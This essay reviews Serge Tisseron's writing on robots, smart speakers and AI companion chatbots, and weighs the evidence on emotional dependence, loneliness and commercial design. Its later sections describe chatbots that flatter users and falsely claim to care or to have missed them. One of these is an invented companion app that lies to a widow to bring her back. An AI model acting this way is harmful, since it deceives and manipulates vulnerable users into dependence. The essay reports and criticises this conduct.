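# Serge Tisseron on ChatGPT and AI companion apps

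## What Tisseron argued about robots and talking machines before ChatGPT

Serge Tisseron, born in 1948, is a French psychiatrist and psychoanalyst who studies how people relate to images, everyday objects and machines. His best-known work in France is the "3-6-9-12" guidelines, which match children's screen use to their age. According to a profile on the AI news site ActuIA, he devised them in 2007 and won an award for them from the Family Online Safety Institute in Washington in 2013. That year, he and the psychologist Frédéric Tordo also founded the Institut pour l'étude des relations homme-robots, an association of researchers who study relations between people and robots. According to a biographical note from Université Paris Cité, he drew a thesis as a comic strip in 1975 and was elected to the Académie des technologies, a French learned body for technology, in March 2016.

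Tisseron had been publishing on robots for seven years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Comparing what he wrote before and after requires a few terms. A generative chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, that composes new replies in ordinary language. A companion app is a chatbot, such as Replika, that a company sells as a friend, confidant or partner. "Talking machines" (*machines parlantes*) is Tisseron's name for voice assistants, smart speakers and chatbots that converse like people. A machine has artificial empathy if it detects a user's emotions and simulates a caring response without feeling anything.

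### The 2015 book: why people believe that a robot feels

Tisseron's book *Le jour où mon robot m'aimera* (2015), "The day my robot will love me", is subtitled "towards artificial empathy". This outline of it relies on a review by Papadoudi-Ros (2018), *Serge Tisseron, Le Jour où mon robot m'aimera*, which quotes him with page numbers. Tisseron observes that American philosophers ask whether a robot will one day have "real intelligence" or "real emotions", whereas he asks why people are so ready to believe that it does.

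Tisseron's argument starts from three relations that adults normally keep apart, which he described in an interview with the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin in about 2015. People use objects and throw them away, look at images as representations of something real or imagined, and communicate through tone of voice and facial expression only with other people. A humanoid robot combines all three relations. Its owner can do what he likes with it, as with any object. It can look like a dream creature or a dead relative, as an image can. And artificial empathy lets him talk with it much as he would with a person.

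Tisseron draws on Donald Winnicott to explain our relation to objects. Winnicott, an English paediatrician and psychoanalyst, described the "transitional object", the comforter or soft toy that a small child holds on to against anxiety. A two-year-old knows that the comforter is not alive and talks to it anyway. Tisseron traces this kind of attachment into adolescence, when people see themselves mirrored in objects, and adulthood, when their possessions give them a sense of where they belong. He argues that Japan has recognised rituals for such ties, while the West has hardly thought about them. He says an object can be its owner's slave, witness to a shared history, accomplice or partner in emotion. A partner in emotion has to give something back, which a comforter cannot do but a robot with artificial empathy will appear to do.

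For a long time, Tisseron writes, people credited images with the powers of living beings, and it was not absurd to speak to them. Disagreement over this belief peaked in the eighth-century dispute over icons, and he takes 787 as the year when the Church ruled that an image is only a sign. The older belief survived the ruling, and Protestants were still fighting it centuries later. He expects people to feel the same ambivalence about whether a robot really contains the emotions it displays.

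As Papadoudi-Ros presents it, this case rests on psychoanalysis and history, with no experiments on users. It explains why people talk to robots without assuming that they are gullible. If people have always talked to things they knew to be lifeless, telling them that a robot is lifeless will do little to stop them.

Tisseron writes that a machine that adapts to its owner's every wish will have unprecedented powers of seduction, "and therefore of manipulation". This matters because the robot will be a "super-informer" as well as a "super-servant", passing on data about its owner. He sees less danger in the machine's intelligence than in what its programmers and maintenance staff will learn about the user and how they might use that information. He also worries that owners may end up preferring robots to people, or treating people as if they were robots.

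Tisseron's usual example was Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels that the Japanese group SoftBank presented in 2014. Its makers claimed that it could recognise emotions from a person's face, words and gestures and adjust its behaviour (Mcdonald, 2015, *Truly empathic robots will be a long time coming*). SoftBank's chief executive went much further and announced a robot with a heart. Tisseron replied in Le Quotidien du Médecin that Pepper has no more heart than a washing machine, and that it simulates affection to reassure people and get them to buy it.

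Tisseron was even harsher about the slogan "emotional robot has empathy", which Papadoudi-Ros connects with European research on emotional computing, particularly Feelix Growing, a project begun in 2006 to develop robots that could read human emotions and respond to them. He called the slogan "not only a lie" but "a poison", because it encourages people to confuse human and machine. For him, empathy implies accepting the other person's freedom, and a program that detects a frown and selects a soothing sentence doesn't do that. His complaint is that buyers will understand "empathy" in its ordinary sense, though an engineer who uses the word only for the detecting and selecting could answer that he is quarrelling over a word.

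Tisseron told the newspaper that companion robots could sell very well because 22 million people in France lived alone. That figure looks too high, since France then had about ten million one-person households. His forecast did not come true, at least for robots, and Pepper never found a mass market. Some 3,000 companies and 7,000 individuals bought one in its first fifteen months, according to the bioethics news site Gènéthique. SoftBank paused production in 2021 because demand was weak.

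Gènéthique's *People will end up asking other human beings to behave like robots* mainly summarizes remarks Tisseron made to *Le Monde* in October 2016, which state his 2015 thesis in its shortest form. He said the real danger begins when people believe that their robot can love: "It won't love us but we will end up loving it." He also explained how liking robots might spoil relationships with people. A robot will always agree with its owner and flatter them. It will not register shame, so an owner who behaves badly in front of it will not feel any. People used to this may lose patience with ordinary human faults.

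Two years later, Tisseron (2018) added a psychological mechanism in *Le robot doit rester un outil comme un autre*, a newspaper column arguing that a robot should remain a tool. He described a "cognitive dissonance" in which a person knows that a machine has no emotions but cannot help behaving as if it had them. He credited the observation to Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, though the term comes from the psychologist Leon Festinger. Tisseron also warned that an owner who believes a robot can suffer might risk his own life to save it from damage, which sounds far-fetched beside the other risks he raised.

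### The 2020 book: the voice and the firms behind it

While Pepper was selling poorly, people in France were starting to use talking machines without bodies at home. Tisseron wrote about these machines in *L'Emprise insidieuse des machines parlantes* (2020) ("The insidious hold of talking machines", subtitled "never alone again"). French speakers also use *emprise* ("hold") for the control that a manipulative partner gains over someone.

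Tisseron described the book's concerns in a debate with Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist at Sorbonne Université who works on emotion detection and had just published a book on emotional robots. The free-software association April published the discussion as *Le robot, mon ami ?*. The transcript is dated July 2018, but the speakers discuss the Covid lockdown and both 2020 books, which puts the debate in the summer of 2020. Tisseron later added clarifications to the transcript in brackets.

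Tisseron said the power of speech to manipulate was "exactly the subject" of his book. He expected many people to welcome the convenience of speaking to a ticket machine. The larger change comes when a machine speaks first, as when a hospital robot greets patients by name and asks whether they slept well. He argued that people will then credit the machine with far more ability than it has. They already do this with smart speakers. They try to catch the device out with trick questions, find that it is not very clever, and look forward to the next model.

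He then separated two judgements that people make about anything they meet. The first is whether it has goals of its own. Machines don't fool people on this point, because people know that a programmer is behind them. The second is whether to admit it to their circle of relationships, which they judge quickly and intuitively. In a bracketed addition, he wrote that people may come to feel as familiar with these machines as with those close to them, and so fail to look critically at attempts to manipulate them. He saw this as the risk, rather than people mistaking the machines for humans. This position is more careful than the talk of poison and confusion in 2015, and harder to refute by pointing out that users know they are dealing with a machine.

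Devillers said that in her experience with older people in care homes and with disabled users, "there is not much confusion". In tests that her team published in 2017, about fifty residents with an average age of 85 found the robots Nao and Pepper amusing. They thought the robots could detect some behaviour, but did not think the robots understood them. Devillers also objected to frightening language in such discussions, which she said makes people forget how little the machines can do. She said that they do not converse or understand anything, and that a user can learn to expose one by leading it into an absurd reply.

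Tisseron and Devillers also clashed over his example of American soldiers who grew attached to their bomb-disposal robots. Some became depressed when a machine was damaged, some asked for military honours for one beyond repair, and some insisted on getting the same unit back, with the same serial number. Devillers objected that these were remote-controlled devices, not robots. Tisseron conceded this and described them as little more than a box on tracks with an arm and a camera. The correction doesn't undermine his point about attachment, but the example fits poorly with the importance he gives to the voice, since these machines had none.

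Tisseron and Devillers held similar views on manipulation. Devillers gave the example of a smart speaker that, when asked for pizza, orders from whichever shop has paid the manufacturer. Her reassurance about users, however, depended partly on how weak the machines of 2020 were. Generative chatbots are much harder to catch out with an odd question. Tisseron's forecast in the same debate has held up well. He said that within a few years people would probably talk a great deal with conversational robots, especially those whose face appeared on a phone screen.

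Much of Tisseron's argument about smart speakers concerned children. He described an Amazon advertisement in which children spend the day alone with a speaker until their father appears at bedtime. He also cited an American campaign that he said presented the speaker to parents as the healthy alternative to screens. Tisseron considered it at least as harmful to young children as screens, because it collects data in ways they cannot understand. He noted that children only begin to understand that others have minds of their own at about four and a half. He extended his 3-6-9-12 guidelines to talking machines, advising against smart speakers before the age of six. The worst use he could imagine was a programme on a screen that tells a child to talk to the speaker, which turns the child into an interface between two machines. Devillers agreed with him about children under six.

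Tisseron focused on the companies behind talking machines in a talk at the business school INSEAD on 27 January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. Lycée François 1er's *Des écrans aux machines parlantes* (2022), a listener's paraphrase of the talk, reports his warning that smart speakers are always on and listening, and that the large technology firms keep the conversations on their servers and use them to gather personal data. (Such speakers normally wait for a wake word before they send a recording, although they sometimes respond by mistake.) About 18 per cent of people in France had a smart speaker in 2020, according to a survey that the account cites. Tisseron ended by describing how people lose their temper with the device and then apologise, or ask it how it is. He argued that they come to depend on it as a companion, and that a connected machine can use their weaknesses to draw out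 more information. Much of the discussion about robots had treated the emotional bond and the collection of data as separate worries, but in this account the bond makes the collection easy.

### Robots as aids in care

Even so, Tisseron did not oppose robots. "Robots are great", he said in the debate with Devillers, and he hoped to live long enough to see very advanced ones. He compared the robotics of 2020 with the cars of 1920, which manufacturers built for decades with little thought for the safety of the people inside. In Le Quotidien du Médecin he called the surgeon's robotic assistant an undeniable advance, and approved of automated hospital trolleys and robots that keep care-home residents mentally active.

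In the Université Paris Cité interview, Tisseron contrasted two ways of programming a companion robot. The first makes the robot its owner's favourite company, always attentive and never talking about itself, which he said could lead to "robot dependence". The second, which he would welcome, makes the robot a go-between that finds neighbours with the same interests, reminds its owner of friends' birthdays and helps choose the presents. He called the second type "humanising" robots, as opposed to humanoid ones, and expected manufacturers to prefer the first because it would sell better. He did not think one type had to exclude the other.

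His most sustained work on the benefits concerns therapy. *L'enfant, les robots et les écrans*, by Tisseron, Tordo and colleagues, brought together clinicians who use tablets, video games and robots with children, many of them autistic. Tisseron's own chapter calls robotic mediation, in which a therapist uses a robot as a go-between with the patient, "a promising field of research". *Robots, de nouveaux partenaires de soins psychiques* (Tisseron and Tordo, 2018) later presented robots as partners in mental health care, with "advances and limits" in its subtitle. Tisseron and Tordo also edited *Pratiquer les cyberpsychothérapies*, a Dunod handbook on treating mental disorders with virtual reality, games and robots.

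In their 2020 editorial *Cyberpsychologie, le tournant*, Tisseron and Tordo warned colleagues against seeing every new habit with machines as an illness. They wrote that some behaviour considered marginal or pathological today could be considered normal tomorrow. This suggests that Tisseron does not consider all affection for machines unhealthy, but they also warned that when objects claim to become human, people risk becoming robotic.

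In therapeutic settings, a professional is usually present, whereas a child alone with a smart speaker has nobody in that role. Pino (2023), in *Les robots sociaux animaloïdes*, a practical guide to animal-like robots for older people, describes sessions with one person or with groups of four to six, generally under supervision. The care team then discusses the results and any ethical questions.

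How well robots work in therapy was still uncertain when Tisseron was promoting them. *Utilisation des jeux vidéo et des robots en psychothérapies* (2021), a review of the research, found many studies but reported that they did not describe precisely how therapists used the technology. The effects of robots on people outside therapy were no better understood. In September 2024, the ethics committee of France's national research centre (Comité d'éthique du CNRS, 2024) was still asking researchers for large, long-term studies, in realistic settings, of how users become attached to their social robots.

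## Simulated intimacy: why he thinks people become attached to chatbots

When the CNRS committee asked for long-term studies in 2024, chatbots were already reaching far more people than Pepper ever had. Tisseron explained why he thinks people become attached to them in a talk in March 2026 and an interview that September. His account comes down to four claims:

1. People spontaneously treat things that talk as persons.
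2. Designers strengthen this tendency on purpose.
3. Many users look for a substitute mother in a machine that is always available and eager to please.
4. They therefore become attached to it as they would to a human being, or even more.

The numbering is not his, and the wording of the third claim comes from a reporter who paraphrased him.

### "Artificial interactions" and maternal machines

In Élucid's interview *Les IA sont plus dangereuses que les écrans et les réseaux sociaux* (2026), Tisseron says that most people discovered talking machines with ChatGPT "in 2024". ChatGPT was released in 2022, though OpenAI demonstrated a much more fluent spoken version in 2024. He thinks smart speakers and Siri, Apple's voice assistant, had prepared people for this. Meanwhile, he says, laboratories were working on systems that could gather information from the web, summarise it and, "above all",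 provoke emotional interactions. He calls these machines "artificial interactions", a term that in French has the same initials, IA, as *intelligence artificielle*.

The pun shifts attention from the machine's abilities to what happens between it and its user. We can ask why someone wishes ChatGPT good night without first deciding whether it is intelligent. Tisseron took a similar approach in 2015, when he left the question of "real emotions" to American philosophers. The new name is slightly misleading, because only the machine's side of the interaction is artificial. Tisseron's whole warning depends on the user's feelings being real.

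In April 2026, Presses universitaires de France published his book *Machines maternelles* ("Maternal machines"), subtitled "When AI takes care of us". That spring he said that people let AI look after them and come to treat it as a caring, mother-like presence. In 2020 he had attributed AI's hold on people mainly to the voice, but he now attributes it to care as well.

### From ELIZA to deceptive anthropomorphism

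ELIZA, the chatbot Weizenbaum created in the 1960s, imitated a therapist of the school of Carl Rogers by turning patients' statements into questions (Pagesy, 2024, *Comment l'IA bouscule le milieu de la santé mentale*). It understood nothing, yet users credited it with emotional involvement in their "therapy". Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

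Tisseron also discussed this in a March talk at Ludoviales, an education conference. "Humans tend to attribute human characteristics to machines", he said, according to Fourcaud (2026), in *At Ludoviales, Serge Tisseron warns*. This is spontaneous anthropomorphism, and it is the part of his argument that research supports best. *Anthropomorphisme*, a review by Nahon, Khamassi and colleagues, gives most weight to the psychologist Nicholas Epley's theory that people explain puzzling things using the model they know best, a human being. They do so more when they want to predict or control the thing, or when they lack company. Like hunger, the need for company grows with deprivation and fades once something satisfies it.

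Nahon and colleagues also expect language models to tempt people more than animals do, because developers train the models on human writing and the models use language far more fully than any animal does. *Vivre avec l'IA ?*, a policy brief from the École normale supérieure in Paris (ENS-PSL), similarly argues that machines that simulate attention, memory and emotional responsiveness trigger "intuitive attributions of sentience", although it assumes that current systems are not conscious.

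Tisseron also accuses AI designers of encouraging this attachment. He told the Ludoviales audience that there is "a deceptive anthropomorphism created by AI designers to keep us hooked". Designers can give a chatbot much of the apparent humanity that someone who talks to his car has to imagine.

Some companies try to profit from the ELIZA effect. Pagesy cites Friend, a pendant unveiled in July 2024 that talks with its wearer. A French government commission of nine experts largely agreed with Tisseron after 55 hearings. According to *L'IA vous flatte pour monétiser votre cerveau, selon un psychiatre* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in Blick, the commission linked the risk of emotional dependence to chatbots that present themselves as human and flatter the user. Its co-chair, the psychiatrist Raphaël Gaillard, described an always available system whose only intention is to keep users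 online.

Intention is hard to prove, though, and a program that learns from human writing will sound somewhat human whether or not anyone wants to hook its users. In 2024 the best-known therapy bot on Character.ai, a platform where users create their own chatbots, was called Psychologist. A psychology student in New Zealand had made it for himself because he could not afford therapy, and he said he never meant it to become popular. By that August it had held more than 154 million conversations. The platform gained from that traffic, but the student had not made the bot to keep strangers hooked. The word "deceptive" fits best when a company adds something the chatbot doesn't need, such as a claim to have missed the user.

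### The substitute mother

According to Fourcaud, Tisseron says that many people (he gives no figure) seek "a kind of maternal substitute" in AI, and that systems designed to please can turn this into dependency.

The closest thing to a test is a survey by Orange, the French telecoms company, of 1,019 adults in France who had recently used a chatbot. Each recalled or imagined a conversation with a chatbot acting as a close friend, romantic partner, professional coach or customer adviser. Whichever role they chose, most pictured an adult woman. Among respondents who imagined the chatbot as a living human adult, 58 per cent of women and 48 per cent of men made it female.

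Orange takes this as a sign of the Mother, one of the inborn patterns the psychoanalyst Carl Jung called archetypes. It also cites the goslings that followed the zoologist Konrad Lorenz as if he were their mother, and concludes that people attach themselves to the role of carer, not to whoever fills it. The figures are weak evidence for this interpretation, because an adult woman is not necessarily a mother and companies have long given their assistants women's names and voices. Orange acknowledges that women may have absorbed the same stereotype as men. The survey also appears to predate ChatGPT, and it excluded anyone who had used a voice-operated bot, so it cannot test the effect of the voice.

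The mother figure is more convincing as a description of how these machines behave. In a psychoanalytic lecture, Joubert (2026) says that AI feeds on our interests and ideas to anticipate our desires, which is roughly what a carer does for a newborn. Donald Winnicott, on whom Tisseron drew in 2015, held that a "good enough" mother adapts almost completely to her baby at first and then less and less, so that the child learns to cope with her failures. A chatbot that always accommodates its user stays at the first stage, so it resembles the mother of a newborn much more than the mother of a ten-year-old, who regularly refuses requests. This application of Winnicott goes further than Tisseron's reported remarks, but it makes his comparison more precise.

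### A confidant every evening

In an invented example, a widow in her sixties opens a companion app every evening and tells it about her day. One evening she writes that her sister forgot her birthday. The app replies that this must have hurt and asks how the two of them usually celebrate.

A lonely user answers the chatbot as she would answer a person, because until recently only people asked her such questions. According to Epley's theory, her loneliness makes this tendency stronger than it would be in someone with plenty of company. The app then sends her a message falsely claiming that it has been thinking about her all afternoon. If the company wrote or encouraged that line to bring her back, this is deceptive anthropomorphism.

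The app is maternal in what it spares her. It is available at three in the morning, brings up no troubles of its own, and agrees with her without having heard the sister's side. After a few months she is saving up the day's events to tell it, and losing it would upset her more than losing touch with a neighbour, so by then Tisseron's fourth claim is true of her.

Tisseron's view that empathy implies accepting the other person's freedom suggests how the app's kind reply differs from the same reply typed by a friend. Intimacy is mutual when either person can refuse the other, and when what one confides can hurt or change the other. The app gives up nothing to reply, and any secret it shares is made up. A friend has given up an evening to listen, and she may confide something in return or say that the widow is being unfair to her sister.

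The American sociologist Sherry Turkle has a similar worry. In *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), according to the publisher's description, she warns that people who use chatbots as friends, lovers or therapists accept what machines can offer as enough.

However, one-sidedness alone doesn't prove harm. People confide in diaries and therapists without hearing confidences in return. But a diary isn't presented as caring about its writer, and a therapist can be moved by what she hears and can disagree.

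### Do users knowingly play along?

Orange used its survey to argue that critics underestimate users. It distinguished attributing human traits to a chatbot from "projective identification", in which the user forgets that the chatbot is software, and found no proven case of projective identification. Most respondents gave the chatbot a human appearance and simple intentions but hesitated to credit it with an inner life. The company describes an "anthropomorphic pact", rather than a trap, under which people treat the machine as human for the sake of the conversation and are "less fooled than one might think".

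Orange says that only 4 per cent of respondents gave their chatbot a perfume because they could not imagine it with skin, but they may simply have found the question silly. Orange also calls its result useful for developing persuasive technologies, so it is not neutral.

Individual users do describe something like a pact. Charlotte, a 30-year-old whom Pagesy interviewed, asked ChatGPT questions between therapy sessions to save money. She never assumed its answers were true, and compared them to advice from a friend that you don't necessarily follow. The psychoanalyst Todd Essig calls the psychology of such exchanges the "techno-subjunctive" (Essig (2026), in *Will Love for Learning Matter Anymore?*). The subjunctive is the grammatical mood for what people suppose or wish, and much talk with chatbots seems to involve this kind of supposing or wishing.

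The pact looks less secure among people who want more than advice. In the survey, the vast majority of those who chose a romantic partner wanted it to feel emotions. Orange also cites a user who noticed that a companion chatbot was giving standard replies, no longer recognised it as their partner, and decided to delete the app. Someone who was only playing along would have lost little by noticing this, so the user apparently knew it was a program but still believed, at some level, that it was answering them personally.

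Tisseron can accept most of the objection, because his argument has assumed since 2018 that users know they are dealing with a machine. Like Annabaa's *الحميمية الاصطناعية*, an Arabic-language article on artificial intimacy, he sees the danger in getting used to relationships built around one's own needs, whatever one believes about the machine. Showing that users are not fooled therefore does little to answer his warning.

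Tisseron sees a risk that people will become attached to chatbots "as to humans", or even more. For psychologists who follow John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth, an attachment figure is someone a person turns to in distress and misses when apart. That figure is also a "secure base", whose support gives the person confidence to go out and deal with the world. Atlantico's *Jusqu'où vont réellement les relations entre IA et intelligence artificielle ?* (2026) notes that some users report comfort from chatbots and distress when they disappear, but that researchers have only begun to ask whether this amounts to attachment. It is reasonable for Tisseron to speak of a risk, but so far only his clinical judgement supports the "or even more".

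### Labourdette's defence of the machine

The French writer Benoît Labourdette thinks a chatbot can be such a base. In *For More Interactions with Machines* (2025), he describes AI as a space of "unconditional respect". He writes that it never insults or humiliates anyone, and that people who gain confidence from it become less fearful with others. His examples are people who were shamed at school for their spelling, and employees who can ask a chatbot a technical question instead of asking a contemptuous boss. He doesn't consider this a simulacrum, because "we know perfectly well" that we are talking to a machine.

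Labourdette cites with approval Tisseron's idea that what matters most is that people not behave like machines towards one another. Both men fear cold, mechanical human relationships, but Tisseron thinks obliging machines may make people less patient with each other, while Labourdette thinks many relationships were already brutal. A month later, in *Artificial Intelligence as confidant*, Labourdette argued that critics of AI as a confidant take human empathy for granted and overlook the violence in social relations.

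Labourdette's objection is fair, because comparing the widow's app with an attentive friend assumes that she has one. But he also flatly rejects as "false" the claim that such exchanges isolate people or make them dependent, and he cites no study to support this.

His "unconditional respect" closely resembles the "unconditional positive regard" that Carl Rogers, whose method ELIZA imitated, asked of psychotherapists. Rogers also asked them to be genuine. A chatbot can express regard but cannot mean it, and respect from something unable to despise you is worth less than Labourdette suggests, though it may still be a relief to someone used to contempt.

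### What is new since 2020

Much of this account already appears in his books of 2015 and 2020, including the spontaneous tendency, the power of the voice and the machine that flatters its owner. In *Cinq concepts fondamentaux de la cyberpsychologie* (2020), he argued that machines with artificial empathy would force psychologists to rethink some of their key concepts.

Tisseron has long criticized the design of these machines, but he now emphasizes it more. He once complained about Pepper, and now accuses a whole industry of "deceptive anthropomorphism". In 2020 he feared a misplaced familiarity with talking machines, whereas he now says people may become more attached to them than to humans. He told Élucid that he wrote his 2020 book to warn of this attachment, which makes his earlier position sound bolder than the one he took in that year's debate.

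In 2015 Tisseron's model was the comforter, a stand-in for the absent mother that the child drags about, chews and eventually forgets. His main addition since then is the mother herself, someone the child depends on and cannot control.

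## Dependence, loneliness and the business of attachment

If people rely on a chatbot as a child relies on its mother, it matters who owns the chatbot and how the owner makes money from it. Tisseron discussed this with Élucid in September 2026, and the magazine quoted him in its headline: "AIs are more dangerous than screens and social media."

Only part of the argument under that headline is in Tisseron's own words. He said that "the voice creates the illusion of human presence", and that people may become attached to talking machines and dependent on them in various ways. He thought the risk was even greater because these machines have a different business model from social media, which rely mainly on the attention economy. The term "economy of attachment" comes from the magazine's introduction, where the editors write that AI is opening up such an economy through extreme personalisation,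 and that Tisseron considers AI the most terrifying soft power ever invented. They also wrote that AI listens to us, flatters us and attaches us to it, though Tisseron had been warning about flattering robots since at least 2016.

In an attention economy, a company sells advertisers the time people spend on its site. In an economy of attachment, it earns money from the bond users form, because they keep paying for a companion they would miss, or buy what it recommends. Hoibian (2026), who writes for the French research centre CRÉDOC, had used the same term in June in *L’IA émotionnelle, un ami qui vous veut du bien ?*, for something she expected but had not yet observed. She thinks technology companies may try to become people's main companion and then steer them towards products and services.

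According to a second-hand account of his May 2025 interview with Le Monde, Tisseron described chatbots as commercial services in disguise. That fits what users told CRÉDOC. They valued a reassuring space where they could say anything without judgement, even though the companies behind it exploit their data. Most of them presumably know that OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions, but the friendly tone makes it easy to forget that what they confide can have commercial consequences.

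Tisseron has long been suspicious of commerce, but in 2015 he was thinking mostly of companies that profit by selling robots and collecting their owners' data. The idea that companies can profit from the attachment itself is newer.

His warning combines three claims that need different evidence: chatbots make people dependent, they deepen loneliness, and companies design them to do both.

### Do chatbots make people dependent?

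The most useful evidence comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial of ChatGPT by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups. Three groups typed, three spoke to a neutral, professional voice, and three spoke to a more expressive and emotionally engaging one. Within each format, one group chose its own topics, another received a personal prompt each day (such as what they were most grateful for), and another received an impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). Every group used a chatbot, and participants decided how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum.

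To measure emotional dependence, the researchers asked how much participants felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they felt when separated from it. The table gives regression coefficients for the scores after four weeks, adjusted for each person's earlier score. A plus sign means a higher score. The sizes of the coefficients in the last two columns are not comparable, because one column is for daily time and the other is for a change of format.

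| Outcome | Scale | More time per day | Engaging voice instead of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| Problematic (compulsive) use | 1 to 5 | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | −0.05 | +0.03 (not statistically significant) |

People who talked longer each day ended the month more dependent, lonelier and less sociable. Tisseron would expect this, but it is only a correlation. A breakup that month, for example, might have led someone to talk to ChatGPT more and also made them lonelier, and adjusting for earlier scores does not rule this out. Hours of use are also a poor guide to harm on their own. In video game research cited by Fang and colleagues, some intense players fared better than lonely people who played casually.

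Tisseron gives the voice a central role in both his 2020 book and his answer to Élucid, which fits poorly with the comparison between voice and text. Participants who spoke to ChatGPT ended up less dependent than those who typed, and they disclosed less about themselves. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing feels more private and leaves users free to imagine whatever voice and personality they like best.

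Tisseron could reply that the comparison adjusts for time, and that the voice seems to have lengthened the conversations. People averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text. If long use does harm, a voice could do harm by prolonging use, and the adjustment would hide it. The advantage of the voice over text also faded among people who talked longest. For them, the neutral voice was associated with more problematic use and less socialising than text was. The trial therefore doesn't show that the voice is harmless, but it gives little support to the idea that people become dependent because the chatbot sounds human.

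Participants with personal prompts scored 0.06 lower on dependence than those who chose their own topics, and among heavy users, impersonal prompts were associated with greater dependence. Someone who asks ChatGPT about everything from recipes to tax forms may come to depend on it without confiding in it.

Fang and colleagues also assigned a male or female voice at random. Participants given a voice of the opposite sex were lonelier and more dependent at the end, by 0.17 and 0.16 respectively. If people were looking for a mother, we would expect a female voice to attract women as well as men. The researchers present this analysis as exploratory, so it is weak evidence at most.

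The trial also provides little evidence about the people Tisseron worries about most. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour. Most (71.5 per cent) had never used a companion app. After a week, the average dependence score was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale. Those who had used companion apps before ended up more dependent, but they may have formed the habit before the trial.

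Tisseron does not appear to have spoken publicly about Replika by name, but the app is a good test of his claims because the company sells it as a companion. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and Campos-Castillo analysed users' accounts of their mental health and described benefits of Replika as well as harm from emotional dependence on it. This kind of research can show that dependence exists and how it develops, but not how common it is.

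According to research on Replika cited by Fang and colleagues, dependent users often see the chatbot as having needs and emotions that they must attend to. These users are looking after the machine, which hardly fits the idea of a maternal machine that is supposed to look after its user and ask for nothing. Tisseron's 2018 warning about owners who believe that a robot can suffer comes closer to describing them.

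People can also become dependent on products that aren't sold as friends. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika based on a survey of 204 people and 30 interviews, found much the same attractions in both. Users liked the personalised replies and emotional resonance they might get from a person, along with constant availability and inexhaustible tolerance, which no person would offer. This supports Tisseron's habit of discussing talking machines as one family, however they are marketed.

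### Do they deepen loneliness?

Tisseron has made this claim less directly, mostly through his worry that owners will come to prefer machines to people.

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, average loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks, by 0.02, and socialising with people also fell. Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. For the same reason, it cannot show whether ChatGPT leaves people lonelier than they would have been without it. Participants given personal prompts ended slightly lonelier (by 0.03) than those who chose their own topics, perhaps because a month of daily questions about their own lives made them notice what was missing.

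CRÉDOC surveyed 3,000 people in France aged 15 and over online in January 2026, using quotas to match the population. Among those under 40, 23 per cent used an AI as psychological support, a friend or a romantic partner. Among people with an AI friend, 39 per cent said the relationship mattered a great deal to them, as did 54 per cent of people with an AI partner.

Forty per cent of people with such a tie said they always or often felt lonely, compared with 18 per cent of everyone else. Emotional use was also more common among people with several health complaints. The rate was 17 per cent among those who reported at least four of five complaints (insomnia, backache, headaches, nervousness and depression) and 6 per cent among those who reported none.

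Yet these users saw friends and relatives in person more often than average and felt they belonged to more communities. People with an AI partner were no more likely than others to be single or to live alone. Hoibian concludes that people need someone to confide in and, almost more, need to matter to that person, and that the number of contacts they have is not the problem. A chatbot can offer them a confidant, or something like one, but they cannot matter to it.

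Hoibian's explanation is plausible, but age may account for part of the pattern. She compares emotional users with the whole population, but they are concentrated among people under 40, who probably see friends more often than retired people do. She also writes that AI does not fill the feeling of loneliness, but a single survey cannot establish this, because the same people might have felt even lonelier without AI.

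The survey also found that emotional users were more likely to report tension and heated arguments with people close to them. Tisseron could take this as support for his old fear that obliging machines make people impatient with one another. But someone who quarrels at home also has a good reason to seek out a chatbot that won't argue. An experiment can separate the two explanations better than a survey. Kuhn, in *Artificial empathy*, describes a 2024 study from Johns Hopkins University in which chatbots flattered their users, who afterwards reacted far more irritably when people contradicted them. This is some of the best support for Tisseron's fear, though it concerns people's reactions soon after a conversation, not their character years later.

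However, Fang and colleagues cite several studies in which even short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness, and one that suggests it may help prevent suicide. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, also report evidence of short-term relief from loneliness and better mood, along with cases of emotional dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm. They found these harms in people with and without diagnosed conditions.

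Replika's users describe such relief. *Social virtual agents and loneliness*, a text analysis of about 85,000 reviews of the app, found companionship and help with mental health among the main themes. Reviews are weak evidence on whether an app works, because people who got nothing from it may have deleted it without reviewing it, but they do make it hard to claim that the comfort is imaginary.

Talking to a chatbot may help someone through a bad night, yet a year of such conversations may gradually replace the phone calls they used to make. Trials lasting a few weeks measure the short-term relief much better than the long-term effects. On present evidence, Tisseron has grounds to warn about long-term use, but the research does not support a flat claim that chatbots make people lonelier.

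### Do companies design for attachment?

The commercial incentive is plain. People worldwide had downloaded companion chatbots roughly half a billion times by June 2025, according to Science Friday's *What Does It Mean To Have A Chatbot Companion?* (2025). Kuhn reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought it the core team of Character.ai. He also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as saying that the average American has fewer than three friends and needs around 15. Zuckerberg was describing loneliness as unmet demand, although he added that computers would not replace human friendships.

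Replika's design shows how a company can cultivate a bond. *La inteligencia artificial que te cuida* ("The artificial intelligence that cares for you", 2025) identifies design features that favour emotional ties, drawing on observation of Replika's Reddit forum, interviews given by the app's founder and the author's own experience as a user. The analysis of 85,000 reviews found that when the company changed how Replika's characters looked, the weight of themes such as companionship and human likeness in the reviews also changed. Neither study shows that the company wanted its users to be unable to leave.

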